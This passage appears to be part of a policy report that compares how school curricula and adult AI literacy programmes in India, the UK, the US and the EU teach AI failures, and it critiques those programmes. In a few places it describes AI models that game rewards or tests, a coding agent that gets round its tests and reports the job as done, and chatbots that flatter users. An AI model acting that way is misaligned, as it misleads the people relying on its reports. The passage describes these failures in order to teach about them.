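India requires the most time. Its Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national board whose schools follow a common curriculum, introduced AI for classes 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) from the 2026–27 school year, according to its circular (CBSE, 2026). The plan was to train teachers over the summer break and begin when schools reopened, according to News On AIR's *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum* (2026). Many Indian schools belong to state boards, so the requirement does not apply to every pupil.

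CBSE's curriculum document, *Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests 50 hours a year in classes 3 to 5 and 100 hours a year in classes 6 to 8, a total of 450 hours over six years. Much of that time is not about AI. The younger pupils study computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into parts, spotting patterns and designing a solution step by step. They use puzzles and worksheets in mathematics and in a subject called The World Around Us. AI lessons begin in class 6 and share the 100 hours with advanced computational thinking and cross-subject projects. For class 9, another CBSE circular (2026) discontinues the board's older AI courses and describes a new component on how an AI project runs from start to finish, with attention to bias and fairness.

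In England, schools have had a legal duty to teach about chatbots since 1 September 2026. The duty comes from the Department for Education's statutory guidance, *Relationships Education, Relationships and Sex Education (RSE) and Health Education* (2025), usually shortened to RSHE. Local Government Lawyer's *New statutory guidance on RSHE* lists four things that pupils should learn about AI:

- Some social media accounts are fake, and their creators made them with AI.
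- Using AI to make sexual images of young people is a crime.
- Deepfakes (realistic forged images, video or sound) are common, can do harm, and can sometimes be identified.
- Chatbots carry risks, such as a false sense of intimacy and harmful advice.

Schools decide for themselves how many hours to give this.

England's schools follow a computing programme that dates from 2013, nine years before ChatGPT was released. Teach Computing's *Back to school 2026* (2026) advises teachers to refine their existing units and to expect a new programme in September 2028. Craig'n'Dave, a company that sells computing lessons, summarises a government-commissioned review in *Curriculum and assessment review*. The summary puts computing at 3% of teaching time for ages 11 to 14, down from 4%. In a 25-hour teaching week, 3% is 45 minutes, or about 28 hours a year. After age 14, only one in ten of the schools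 surveyed teaches computing to all pupils.

England's new national curriculum is in draft. The Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026) opened a consultation that runs from 30 November 2026 to 7 February 2027. The government intends to publish the final curriculum in summer 2027, with first teaching in September 2028. The department's *The draft national curriculum in England* (2026) does not list AI as a separate subject. Woollacott's *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul* (2026) reports that pupils as young as five will learn to spot misinformation, and that secondary pupils will learn to recognise bias and understand how algorithms and AI-generated content shape what they see. A broader computing GCSE, the exam pupils take at about 16, will combine programming with practical skills in data and AI.

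*Teach AI Literacy* (Robertson, 2025) is an optional guide for upper primary and secondary teachers in Scotland. Robertson wrote it at the University of Edinburgh with support from representatives of the Scottish Government and Education Scotland, the national education agency. Its learning outcomes resemble those of the Scottish curriculum, but in the foreword a director of Education Scotland calls them "not official additions to the curriculum". They are meant to help teachers until a longer curriculum reform is complete. The guide does not recommend generative AI for the early years, and many of its outcomes begin only in later primary or secondary school.

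*The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) reports that thirty-seven American states had published official AI guidance for schools by August 2026. Guidance gives schools a blueprint they can use, but a state can publish it without requiring any lessons. Utah goes further, with a state law that requires districts to have AI policies by July 2027. That duty falls on administrators, however, and a district could decide which tools pupils may use and when they must declare using them without teaching anyone why a chatbot makes things up.

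AI education reaches Utah's classrooms mainly through teachers. Over the past year, Matt Winters, the state's AI education specialist, led training for more than 7,000 of them, almost a third of the state's public school teachers. South Carolina is one of the 13 states without guidance, yet its Charleston district has written its own policy and a course for pupils. Whether a state has published guidance is therefore a poor indicator of whether its pupils learn about AI.

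Wyoming's Profile of a Graduate expects school leavers to identify and use credible sources, but this competency does not mention AI. *Schools Play Game of Media Literacy Catch-Up as AI Use Rises* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that teachers there have been working out how it applies to chatbots.

### Which failures the documents cover

The table uses the four levels applied earlier to the OECD and European Commission's framework: absent, named, explained and practised.

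| System | Status, pupils and time | Invented facts | Flattery | Pursuing the wrong goal | Deception by a model | Limits of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Curriculum in force; ages 8–14; across subjects; 50, then 100 hours a year suggested | Absent; nearest: "verify information" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named: over-reliance on AI |
| England | Statutory; relationships and health lessons; no set hours | Absent; nearest: harmful advice | Absent; nearest: false intimacy | Absent | Absent; nearest: deepfakes and fake accounts made by people | Absent |
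| Scotland | Optional guide; upper primary and secondary; all subjects; no set hours | Explained: the model predicts likely words and has no store of verified facts | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named: users may know too little to spot an error |
| Utah | District policies compulsory by July 2027; no pupil hours | Named, in teacher training | Not reported | Not reported | Named, in an official's advice: "A program can lie" | Named, in the same advice: pupils must be able to fix AI-written code |
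| Wyoming | General graduate competency; no hours | Absent; nearest: credible sources | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Five Big Ideas | Draft guidelines for curriculum writers; ages 5–18; no hours | Absent | Absent | Absent; nearest: misleading patterns in data | Absent | Absent |

The levels apply only to parts of these documents. India's row covers the rationale, aims and stage outlines, and Scotland's covers the guide's introduction to generative AI, so a detailed learning outcome in either document could go further. England's row covers the four AI topics in the RSHE guidance, and the last row covers the chart on machine learning. The evidence for Utah and Wyoming is weaker because it comes from what officials and teachers told reporters. England's draft curriculum has no row because its wording may still change.

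The curricula cover invented facts most fully, though only Scotland's guide explains why AI models produce them. None of the documents covers AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. What is taught about AI follows school subjects fairly closely, because teaching in each subject applies that subject's usual approach to AI.

### Computing lessons teach rewards but not bad ones

Computer science is the natural place to learn that a system can earn its reward without doing what people wanted. AI4K12, an American initiative, comes close to teaching this. Its poster, *Five Big Ideas in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the subject into perception, representation and reasoning, learning, natural interaction and societal impact. Its *Gradeband progression charts*, intended for people who write standards and curricula, set out what pupils in four age bands should know and be able to do for each idea.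 In *Computational Thinking & Artificial Intelligence, Classes 3–8*, a webinar for Indian teachers, the school board CBSE credits the framework with shaping American curricula and teacher training.

The chart on learning, AI4K12's *Draft Big Idea 3* (2020), introduces reward early and builds on it at every stage:

- **Ages 5 to 7.** Computers learn by finding patterns in data or by trial and error.
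- **Ages 8 to 10.** Pupils explain reinforcement learning. The suggested demonstration is a character that moves around a grid with obstacles and hazards, and over many attempts learns the best move from each square.
- **Ages 11 to 13.** Pupils contrast it with learning from labelled examples. A label tells the system the right answer, whereas a reward tells it only how well it is doing, so it may need hundreds of thousands of attempts.
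- **Ages 14 to 18.** Reinforcement learning becomes a search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that "maximizes the reinforcement signal". Pupils also decide which problems suit this method.

This material is clear and correct, though limited, and covers considerably more than the single sentence in the OECD and European Commission's framework. A pupil who followed all of it would understand the third step of training a language model, in which a computer scores the results.

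However, the chart does not cover specification failure. For the 8-to-10 band, AI4K12 describes the reward signal as indicating "whether the computer's actions are leading to good or bad outcomes". That is true in chess, where winning is the goal. Elsewhere, the signal shows only whether the actions score well on a measure that someone chose. No row of the chart has pupils choose a reward or look for a way to earn one that its designer would dislike.

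A small change to the grid demonstration could show this. Suppose the character has 40 moves, and reaching the goal, six moves from the start, earns 10 points and ends the game. To encourage exploration, the teacher adds a gem two moves from the start and six from the goal, which gives one point each time the character steps on it. Walking straight to the goal earns 10 points. Stepping on and off the gem until move 34 and then walking to the goal earns 27 points, 17 of them from the gem. With enough trial and error, the character would learn to waste time in this way, even though the learning procedure worked correctly.

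The closest material in the chart is about training data. In an exercise for the youngest pupils, the healthy foods are all green vegetables and the unhealthy ones are doughnuts, cake and sweets, and the class considers how a computer would classify a green gummy bear. Pupils aged 8 to 10 learn about an Amazon program for sorting job applications that became biased against women because it was trained to imitate past hiring. By the last stage, pupils learn that algorithms will use any correlation in the training data that lowers their error rate, even a misleading one.

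That last idea is very close to specification failure, which involves actions that raise the reward rather than correlations that lower the error rate. But AI4K12 presents it as a lesson about bias, and the chart's remedy for bias is to examine the data and balance them. A pupil who knew only that remedy would not recognise the gummy bear problem in the gem game, because the game has no dataset to balance.

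The age of the text probably explains some of this. The current file has a 2026 date in its name, but its pages still carry the release notice from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The chart teaches older pupils that "recurrent networks" are the type used for language, and it omits the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. It also doesn't mention training on human ratings, so a pupil could learn everything in the chart and still be unable to explain why chatbots flatter their users.

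Lessons based on the chart can have the same limits. The Czech organisation AI dětem bases its *Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Primary and Secondary Schools* on the Five Big Ideas. One of its 45-minute lessons, *How computers learn to play games*, cites the chart's row on learning from experience and teaches 11-to-15-year-olds that machines learn through trial and error. The lesson gives teachers a good opportunity to ask what happens when the points that reward the machine are badly chosen, but its stated aim does not include this question.

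Other American guidance approaches the same subject through designers' values. AI4K12's *Draft Big Idea 5* (2022), the chart on societal impact, treats the design of AI as both a technical and an ethical matter, and notes that the people affected may have different values. The Computer Science Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence Design Brief* (2026) similarly advises people who write state standards that pupils in the middle grades should explain how people's goals and values can influence the design of AI, and how the design process can incorporate them. This guidance covers whose goals a system serves, but not the case in which everyone agrees on the goal and the system learns a different one, as in the gem game.

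India's emphasis on computational thinking has a strength and a related weakness. A child who writes step-by-step instructions soon finds that a machine follows them as written, even when the child meant something else, which is half of specification failure. But CBSE also describes decomposition, pattern-spotting and stepwise design as the same reasoning processes that power AI. That description fits a conventional program better than a language model, which nobody wrote line by line. A student who expects to trace each error to a faulty step won't find one when a language model invents someone's birthday.

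### Advice on chatbots concentrates on checking facts

Guidance for pupils who use chatbots mostly concerns whether the answers are true. Among the documents compared here, the best explanation of why they might not be comes from Scotland. Robertson writes that a tool like ChatGPT produces an answer by predicting which word is likely to come next, with "a pinch of randomness", and does not draw on a database of verified facts. Its output is therefore not reliable or repeatable, and may be inconsistent. A teacher of any subject could explain this in two minutes, and it gives pupils a reason to check answers even if they have never seen a mistake.

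Like the OECD and European Commission's framework, the guide leaves out the part that developers' scoring of tests plays. The point about databases also needs an update. Many chatbots now search the web and show links, and a pupil who sees the links may conclude that the warning no longer applies. (Robertson expected this sort of thing, and jokes that her information will stay accurate for "about five minutes".)

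One of her examples is a chatbot that recommended eating rocks, which anyone can see is wrong. She adds that a subtle error can be just as much of a problem in education, because the user may not know enough to notice it. This limits how well people can oversee chatbots, and it affects pupils more than almost anyone else because they use chatbots largely for subjects they have not yet learned.

India's CBSE curriculum covers the subject in less detail. In the curriculum's rationale, CBSE expects regular teaching of AI ethics to help pupils verify information, detect bias and recognise when they are relying on AI too much, but it does not explain why the information might be false. Utah's training for teachers starts with how AI works and covers bias, hallucinations, ethics and privacy. How much of this reaches pupils depends on the teacher.

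Curricula probably focus on facts for a practical reason. Schools first encountered chatbots through homework, and a teacher can look up a false date or an invented reference in an essay and mark it wrong. Teachers don't see flattery, because pupils hand in the essay and not the conversation in which a chatbot called it excellent.

The habit of checking sources can give false security. Jonathan Broersma, who teaches ten- and eleven-year-olds in Wyoming, tells Vilcarino that his pupils use AI for small tasks such as researching a topic or getting feedback on an essay, and that he wants them to have the sources so they can verify the information. This is the right check for research, but feedback such as a compliment on an essay has no source to verify. The pupils would need a different check, such as asking the chatbot for the essay's worst paragraph or showing the essay to a person.

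### Relationships lessons come close to flattery

England's guidance on relationships, sex and health education (RSHE) covers chatbots as something a lonely teenager might talk to. According to Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes lessons, schools must now teach the risks of chatbots, which can create false intimacy or offer harmful advice. Oak's own lesson on seeking support online is for year 10, when pupils are 14 or 15.

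The PSHE Association's *Chatbots, fake friends and relationships education* (2026) reports that 80% of young people use chatbots and that almost a third of those users believe chatbots can feel things and be their friend. The association, the national body for teachers of personal, social, health and economic education, has produced lessons on AI, rights, safety and wellbeing to go with the new duty.

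False intimacy and flattery overlap, because a companion that always agrees is pleasant company, but they can occur separately. A pupil may know that a chatbot is not a friend and still believe it when it praises a weak argument or a bad business idea. The RSHE topic covers the emotional risk of false intimacy but not the risk of believing flattery.

The phrase "harmful advice" also names an effect without its cause. If a pupil tells a chatbot they plan to revise all night on energy drinks, it might encourage them because it has picked up bad information about caffeine, or because training on human ratings has made it more likely to agree. A pupil can address the first problem by checking the facts, but the second calls for asking the question without revealing the plan. A teacher who knew about the second cause could explain it in one sentence of the compulsory lesson, but in England that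 lesson is part of RSHE, and the teachers who know most about how training works are more likely to teach computing.

### Media literacy looks for a human deceiver

Curricula cover deception mostly under media literacy, the skill of judging what one reads and watches. Three of the four AI topics in England's relationships, sex and health education (RSHE) guidance are about what people do with AI. The plans for England's new curriculum have the same focus, with lessons on misinformation from the age of five and on AI-generated content in secondary school.

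The United States also emphasises media literacy. At least half of the states have laws to advance media literacy education, and 11 have passed new ones since January 2024, according to a count by the campaign group Media Literacy Now, reported by Vilcarino. As with AI guidance, the count overstates what pupils receive, because media literacy is not always a required course. Vilcarino also cites a national survey in which 61% of elementary school educators said their pupils struggled "a lot" to tell AI-generated content from other content, compared with 44% in middle schools and 38% in high schools.

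Forgery is a serious problem and schools are right to teach pupils about it, but the skills transfer poorly to chatbots. Much of this teaching trains pupils to ask whether a machine made something. Chatbot users already know that a machine wrote the reply, and need to know whether it is right. Its origin doesn't settle that, because AI-generated text is often true and plenty of human writing is false.

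The other standard technique is to ask who made a message and what they wanted. This works well on a fake account or a doctored video, which somebody made for a purpose. It doesn't help when a chatbot's answer includes an invented court case, because nobody wanted the case to exist. A suspicious pupil may find no culprit and conclude that the answer is safe. When an AI agent conceals a shortcut, asking who benefits only leads the pupil back to the user, who set the task.

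Only one passage in this comparison makes the machine itself the source of the deception. Kristina Yamada, a technology specialist at Utah's board of education, is quoted by Gecker and Bynum as suggesting that younger children be told: "People can lie. A program can lie. A robot can lie." "Lie" suggests an intention that a program need not have, and the remark doesn't indicate when a program would lie. Still, it is a better starting point for a seven-year-old than the idea that a dishonest person is behind every false statement.

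### Supervising AI has no subject of its own

Three of the six rows in the table mention oversight, each making a different point. CBSE warns against pupils letting AI do their thinking. Robertson is concerned with errors that a learner cannot see. Yamada advises that older pupils can use ChatGPT to write code but must be able to fix it when it stops working.

Yamada's version is the most practical of these, though it assumes that a faulty program will stop running. Code that runs but gives slightly wrong results is harder to deal with, as is code written to pass its tests without solving the problem, because the pupil would not know there was anything to fix.

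None of these passages covers agents that act faster than their users can read, or how a long run of correct answers makes people stop checking. This hardly matters for nine-year-olds, who should use a chatbot only with a teacher, if at all, and who look at one answer at a time. It matters more for pupils close to leaving school. Many will soon have jobs in which they give an agent a task and receive a summary at the end, and those in England will leave school before the new curriculum starts.

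No existing subject clearly covers the topic. Computing teachers explain how to build a system, media literacy starts from finished content, and RSHE covers relationships and health. Supervising a machine is closer to what a driving instructor or laboratory technician teaches, which includes where to look, how often, and what to lock beforehand. England's draft computing programme and the content of its new computing GCSE are open for comment until 7 February 2027, and AI4K12 is still accepting feedback on all five of its charts.

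## What programmes for adults and workers teach

Adults have no curriculum, so what they learn about AI depends on their employer, on public campaigns and on the courses they happen to find. Most governments offer adults free courses and leave employers to decide whether to train anyone. The European Union is the exception because it has an AI literacy duty. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), a brief for the think tank interface, describes this duty as the first to cover a whole economy.

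### What European law requires of employers

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It binds providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. A twelve-person estate agency that writes its letters with a chatbot is a deployer, but someone using the same chatbot at home is not. The duty covers an organisation's staff and anyone else who operates AI on its behalf, such as a contractor.

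The original text of the *EU AI Act* required these organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Commission never defined "sufficient" or prescribed a curriculum, test or certificate.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, replaced the article. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but does not oblige them to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The duty still applies to the same organisations and covers the same people, and employers must consider what their staff already know and where they will use the system.

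The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls the new version an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model. An employer that does nothing is still in breach, but one that gives everyone a suitable course has probably complied, even if half of them learn nothing from it. The practical change may be modest, because "to their best extent" had already softened the old duty.

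The lawmakers' stated reason was that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. They moved some of the work to public authorities. The Commission and member states must now support employers, the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. The lawmakers suggest that the authorities draw on existing frameworks, including the one the OECD and the Commission wrote for schools. That framework does not cover systems that pursue the wrong goal or mislead their users, so guidance for adults could omit these topics too.

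Many descriptions of Article 4 are out of date. Velasco and colleagues published a brief on 25 August 2026, a month after the amendment took effect, but it still describes the amendment as provisional and the "sufficient level" as the current requirement.

Article 4 mentions no particular failure. Article 14 does mention one, automation bias, but for far fewer people. It concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. Providers must supply these in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, and also lets them override or stop the system. The Omnibus did not reword Article 14, but it postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. In December 2026, therefore, the Act's only explicit requirement about automation bias does not yet apply to anyone.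 (Being aware of the tendency is also not the same as resisting it, which is a matter for experiments.)

### Four public programmes

The law does not prescribe any content, so what adults learn depends on the course they take. The four programmes compared here differ considerably in length and purpose.

- **The American framework.** The US Department of Labor published *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* on 13 February 2026 as guidance for employers and trainers. Its five content areas are understanding AI principles, exploring uses, directing AI, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly.
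- **The American text-message course.** The US Department of Labor launched *Make America AI-Ready* in March 2026 with Arist, a company that sells training technology. It takes about ten minutes a day for seven days.
- **The British benchmark.** Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) lists six skills. Anyone who completes an approved course covering all six receives a virtual badge. Companies develop the courses, some of which take under 20 minutes, according to the UK government. The target is to train 10 million workers by 2030.
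- **Elements of AI.** The company MinnaLearn and the University of Helsinki created this free online course in 2018. More than two million people have signed up for Elements of AI. Its introductory part has six chapters and 25 exercises.

| Programme | Invented facts | Flattery | Pursuing the wrong goal | Deception by a model | Limits of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American framework | Named; checking is a listed skill | Absent; nearest: misleading prompts | Absent; nearest: human decisions about goals | Absent | Named: over-reliance |
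| American text course | Explained and practised | Absent; nearest: learning from answers that users like | Absent | Absent; nearest: "AI isn't lying; it's guessing" | Named: more caution when stakes are high |
| British benchmark | Named: "AI is not always accurate" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent; nearest: deciding when to rely on AI |
| Elements of AI | Absent; nearest: forged evidence | Absent | Absent; nearest: suggestions driven by clicks | Absent; nearest: forged video and voices | Named: reasons for a decision can be hard to trace |

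The British row lists what a course must cover to earn the badge, though individual courses may cover more. The last row covers two parts of Elements of AI, the chapter on society and an older Irish edition of the section on neural networks. It does not cover the course's update on language models and tools like ChatGPT, which is described in *Popular AI basics course expanded with current topics and resources*.

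### Adults learn to check facts

The text course gives the fullest account of invented facts. *Make America AI Ready*, a review by Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reproduces all seven lessons. On the first day, learners read that AI predicts which words are likely to follow others and can therefore sound confident while being wrong. The second day introduces the word "hallucination", with invented statistics and sources as examples. On the sixth day, learners ask a chatbot for the best local restaurants, then correct and fact-check the list.

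This is good teaching for about an hour of text messages. Like Scotland's guide for schools, it covers prediction but not how developers' tests have rewarded guessing. It also mixes up outdated and invented information, which the OECD and Commission's restaurant exercise keeps separate. In one quiz question, a user follows ChatGPT's recommendation for Mexican food and finds a nail salon. The correct answer is that the training data predates the change, which makes the recommendation outdated.

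The Department of Labor's framework defines checking more broadly. Workers should look for false claims and fabricated content, but also for missing steps, flawed logic and faulty assumptions. For example, if a sales forecast uses correct figures but wrongly assumes that December is a typical month, looking up each figure would not reveal the mistake.

Elements of AI covers the subject less directly, but what it teaches may stay useful for longer. Its chapter *The societal implications of AI* discusses an Oxford estimate that 47% of American jobs are at risk from automation, and argues that the exact figure, the complicated method and the university's name make the estimate sound more reliable than it is. The same scepticism would help someone reading a polished answer from a chatbot.

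The course also has two exercises on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Someone who has done them could work out how likely a confident answer is to be wrong. Suppose that 4% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that it expresses doubt in 5% of its right answers and 39% of its wrong ones. (Kelly and colleagues found the 39% figure for Anthropic's models on easy questions, and the other two are invented.) Of 10,000 answers, 400 are wrong, and 244 of those express no doubt. Of the 9,600 right answers, 9,120 express no doubt. A confident answer therefore has a 2.6% chance of being wrong, compared with 4% for answers in general. Confidence is only weak evidence that an answer is right, so the user still has to check whatever matters.

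### The explanation of flattery stops one step short

None of these programmes teaches that a chatbot may agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Arist's text course comes close in its second-day lesson, which describes training in three steps: study, predict and improve. In the third step, AI "is rewarded for correct answers", and when users like a response, it learns that the approach worked.

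The lesson treats liked answers and correct answers as the same thing, but people can like an answer that is wrong. One more sentence saying so would have turned the third step into an explanation of flattery. The quiz that follows recommends clear instructions and "helpful feedback", so learners may think that their approval makes the system more accurate, and that it does so immediately. Clicking a thumbs-up does not retrain the model on the spot, though developers may use such ratings in later training.

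That day's challenge, in which learners ask a chatbot to "roast" them in the style of a film trailer, could be adapted into a decent exercise on the subject. Learners could paste in a real plan and ask for a roast, then ask for praise in a new conversation. If both replies are fluent and persuasive, the learner has seen how far a chatbot's verdict can depend on the request. The Department of Labor's framework could also cover this where it warns against "vague or misleading prompts", but that warning is about ambiguity, and a clear prompt can still reveal the answer its author hopes for.

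Elements of AI has an example of the same mechanism outside chatbots. People who searched LinkedIn for a woman called Andrea would see a suggestion that they meant Andrew. The system used clicks to measure relevance, so if a few people clicked on Andrew out of curiosity, it would promote him further. Like AI4K12's chart for schools, the course presents its example only as a lesson about bias in the data, although the example also shows a badly chosen measure of success.

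### "AI isn't lying; it's guessing"

The text course teaches that "AI isn't lying; it's guessing," which goes further than leaving deception out. The line is easy to remember, discourages learners from imagining malice, and is fair when an AI invents a restaurant. But it fails as a general rule, because a coding agent that gets around the tests and reports the job as done is not making a bad guess about a missing fact.

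A technology specialist at Utah's school board suggests telling young children that a program can lie. A federal department tells American adults the opposite. To judge when to be suspicious of a system, people would need to know what it was rewarded for and whether anyone could tell finished work from work that only looks finished.

The programmes also give little help with agents. In the Department of Labor's framework, managing AI systems is an advanced capability beyond basic literacy. This order of study doesn't suit agents, because an office worker can now ask one to book travel or tidy a shared folder without further training, and the first mistake may be to delete a file rather than to write something false.

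Two of Skills England's six skills involve automation or changing a tool's settings, and its examples include software that sends reminders. The safety skills are checking outputs, spotting errors, and recognising patterns and trends. A clinic receptionist could therefore meet the whole benchmark and set up automatic reminders without having learned to send the first ten to a colleague as a test. If the software then sent 300 patients the wrong date, the receptionist could spot the error afterwards but would have to phone all of them to correct it.

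The text course has the best general advice on oversight. Its last lesson sorts tasks by consequences: brainstorming needs little checking, work emails need a review, and medical, legal, financial or safety decisions always need verification. But like the other programmes, it assumes that a person who checks the output will find the error. One quiz question concerns a colleague who submits a report without reading it, but none covers a colleague who starts skimming reports after reading many good ones.

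### Does it matter who writes the course?

Critics of company-made courses expect them to promote use and understate failure. Velasco and colleagues observe that corporate training aims at productivity, while Article 4 is about understanding risks. In FE Week's *AI Skills Hub risks copy and paste of past failure*, a critic warns that the British government's course website could become a marketing tool for expensive courses, because users who come for free training soon find modules that charge a fee. Castleman and colleagues object that the final lesson of the text course sends learners to an Arist-sponsored AI summit featuring the motivational speaker Tony Robbins.

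The arguments for involving companies are their reach and their current knowledge. Britain's programme involves Google, Microsoft and IBM, and PwC UK designed the website with a public innovation agency (PwC UK, 2026). A government department would struggle to write and update so many courses alone. Companies that build models are also the first to learn about new failures, as Anthropic was with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Despite their criticisms, Castleman and colleagues praise the text course for needing no app or account.

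The course's content supports part of the critics' case. Learners read that better results are "completely in your control". One quiz describes a friend who tried AI and got "useless junk", and the answer marked correct is that the friend's prompt was too vague. Vague prompts are often the cause, but this answer teaches people to blame themselves for faults that no prompt can fix. Only one of the seven daily challenges includes fact-checking. In the last challenge, learners ask a chatbot to plan how they can use AI more.

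The criticism that the company-made course understates failure is less well supported. The course explains hallucination more fully than the government's framework does, and repeatedly tells people to verify what they read. Both have the same gaps on flattery, deception and agents, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, although the department did consult employers and training providers when it wrote the framework.

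Governments have their own reasons to promote AI use. The British government links wider adoption to as much as £140 billion a year in economic output, and Skills England presents confidence as valuable because confident people are more likely to use AI at work. Even critics tend to ask for topics other than flattery, misleading reports and agents. Castleman and colleagues, for example, reasonably suggest that a follow-up course should cover workplace monitoring, bias, the power of large technology companies and more of the mathematics.

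The text course seems to offer little of the current knowledge that was promised. Castleman and colleagues think that "patterns in, predictions out" makes AI sound more mechanical and less opaque than it is. They suspect that a language model wrote some of the lessons, drawing on old explanations of language models. A detection program rated the passages they tested as entirely AI-generated, though they put little weight on that result. The course also tells people to share their monthly expenses on day four and never to share income data on day seven, a contradiction that a human editor should have caught.

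Arist sells training and does not build AI models, so its course is weak evidence about what Google or Anthropic would write about their own products. In Britain, the government's standard may affect what a course teaches more than who writes it does. A company can earn the government's badge for its course without mentioning flattery, deception or agents, because none of the six skills requires those topics. If Skills England added a requirement to test whether a chatbot's verdict changes when the user's opinion does, every company that wanted the badge would have to teach that test.

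### Does any of this training work?

Velasco and colleagues write that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. They offer three reasons. Employers train for productivity. The market has no minimum quality standard, since the Commission does not accept completion of any course as proof of compliance. Researchers also lack a suitable test. According to a 2024 review by Lintner, the validated tests of AI literacy were built for students and the general public, few had been checked beyond basic validity, and none had been checked across cultures.

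MinnaLearn sells employers a 60-minute course called Get AI Ready, which it advertises as "the required training for capable, safe AI adoption". This may only mean that staff need training before they use AI, but a manager could easily think the law requires this course, when it requires no particular one.

The claim about evidence is plausible but narrower than it sounds. The brief has no methods section and does not describe a search for evaluations. Lintner's review came out before Article 4 applied and examined tests of literacy, not courses. Its findings can explain why good evaluations would be scarce, but they don't establish that none exist. A lack of evidence also doesn't mean that the training fails. Researchers have run experiments on teaching people to check AI answers, which can be informative even if they weren't designed with Article 4 in mind.

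The amendment weakens the claim further. Velasco and colleagues measure programmes against a duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, which a course could meet only if people learned enough from it. The present duty is to take supportive measures, which an employer can show with a training plan and attendance records. Compliance no longer depends on whether staff can then recognise a bad answer, although that is still the more important question.

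Skills England's *Skills for AI* page presents findings from workshops, surveys and employers' case studies, along with guidance on designing training. Such sources can show what employers find difficult and which courses people like, but an employer would need a comparison to find out whether a course improves judgement. It could train half of its 200 staff this month and the rest next month. Between the two sessions, it would show everyone the same twenty AI answers, four of them wrong, and count the wrong answers each group accepted and the right ones it rejected.

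Velasco and colleagues want governments to commission a validated test before anyone issues certificates. In the meantime, they propose three tiers of training: a baseline for everyone, an operational tier for people whose jobs require AI, and an oversight tier for those in charge of high-risk systems. Only the oversight tier calls for an assessment of competence. The other two call for a record of the training, and the operational tier adds a written rationale. An employee whose AI agent writes to customers would presumably fall in the operational tier, since the Act does not class ordinary correspondence as high-risk. The employer would then have a record of the employee's training but no evidence that the employee could tell when to stop the agent.

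## How lessons demonstrate failure in the classroom

Demonstrating a failure is harder than naming it in a framework, because a teacher has to produce it in front of a class with whatever software the school allows. Teachers mostly show a striking error, have pupils check claims against sources, or let them notice flattery. A few have pupils train or instruct a small system and watch it pursue a goal. These lessons are hard to find, and most stop just before anything goes wrong.

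### The map of the world

*Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker, 2026) describes a training day for teachers and principals from Charleston County, South Carolina, held at a high school on 22 July 2026. The speaker, Amanda Bickerstaff, heads AI for Education, an organisation that trains teachers and helps schools write AI policies. She asked an AI tool to "create a map of the world" and projected the result, and the audience gasped and laughed. Gecker and Bynum report that the map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa", and gave dozens of other countries misspelt or meaningless names. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children not to trust these tools too much.

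The demonstration takes a minute and pupils will remember it. It also corrects many children's belief that a computer either gives the right answer or shows an error message.

But errors in a picture are weak evidence of errors in text. An image generator draws the letters of a label as part of the picture, so it can garble a name that a chatbot would spell correctly in a sentence. If the class then asked a good current chatbot to list the seven countries that border Mali, it would almost certainly get them right. Pupils who see only the map may decide that AI is bad at geography. Seeing the typed list as well teaches them that success or failure at one task is a poor guide to the next.

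The map's errors are also unusually easy to catch. Pupils can see that "Sopth" is wrong without checking an atlas, whereas an invented study about teenagers and sleep looks just like a real one. Lehigh University's *Ai Literacy in Education* has a better example for this purpose, an AI-generated map of the Underground Railroad, the routes that enslaved Americans followed to freedom. The outline of the United States is recognisable and the title is right, but the place names are wildly inaccurate. Pupils new to the topic can't tell how much of the rest to believe.

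The demonstration is also going out of date. Four weeks after the Charleston session, Gizmodo's *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use* (2026) tested four chatbots by requesting a map of the United States. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude drew accurate maps, while Google's Gemini produced gibberish, including a state called "Nontana". A world map has more labels and is probably harder, but a teacher who tries the demonstration this winter may well get a good map. If she has just told the class not to trust the chatbot, some pupils will reasonably conclude that the problem is fixed.

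Classroom demonstrations of failure can stop working as models improve. Teachers used to ask chatbots how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", but the instructor's guide to *The Bullshit Machines*, an online course about language models, now describes that as a difficulty of early versions. CodeHS's middle school lesson *Can You Stump an AI?* has the same weakness because, as its title implies, it depends on the AI making mistakes.

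One solution is to control the model, as the American publisher Code.org does in *Interacting with Language Models*, a 45-minute lesson that runs on the publisher's own chatbot. According to the teacher's notes, the chatbot isn't one of the well-known models, is not especially good at summarising popular culture, and will make at least one mistake on any of the suggested prompts. The lesson will therefore work every time, but pupils practise on a weaker system and may expect too many errors from the one on their phones.

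A teacher could instead keep the July map, write the date on it and show it next to a new one. Comparing the two can teach students how quickly these systems change, however the new map turns out.

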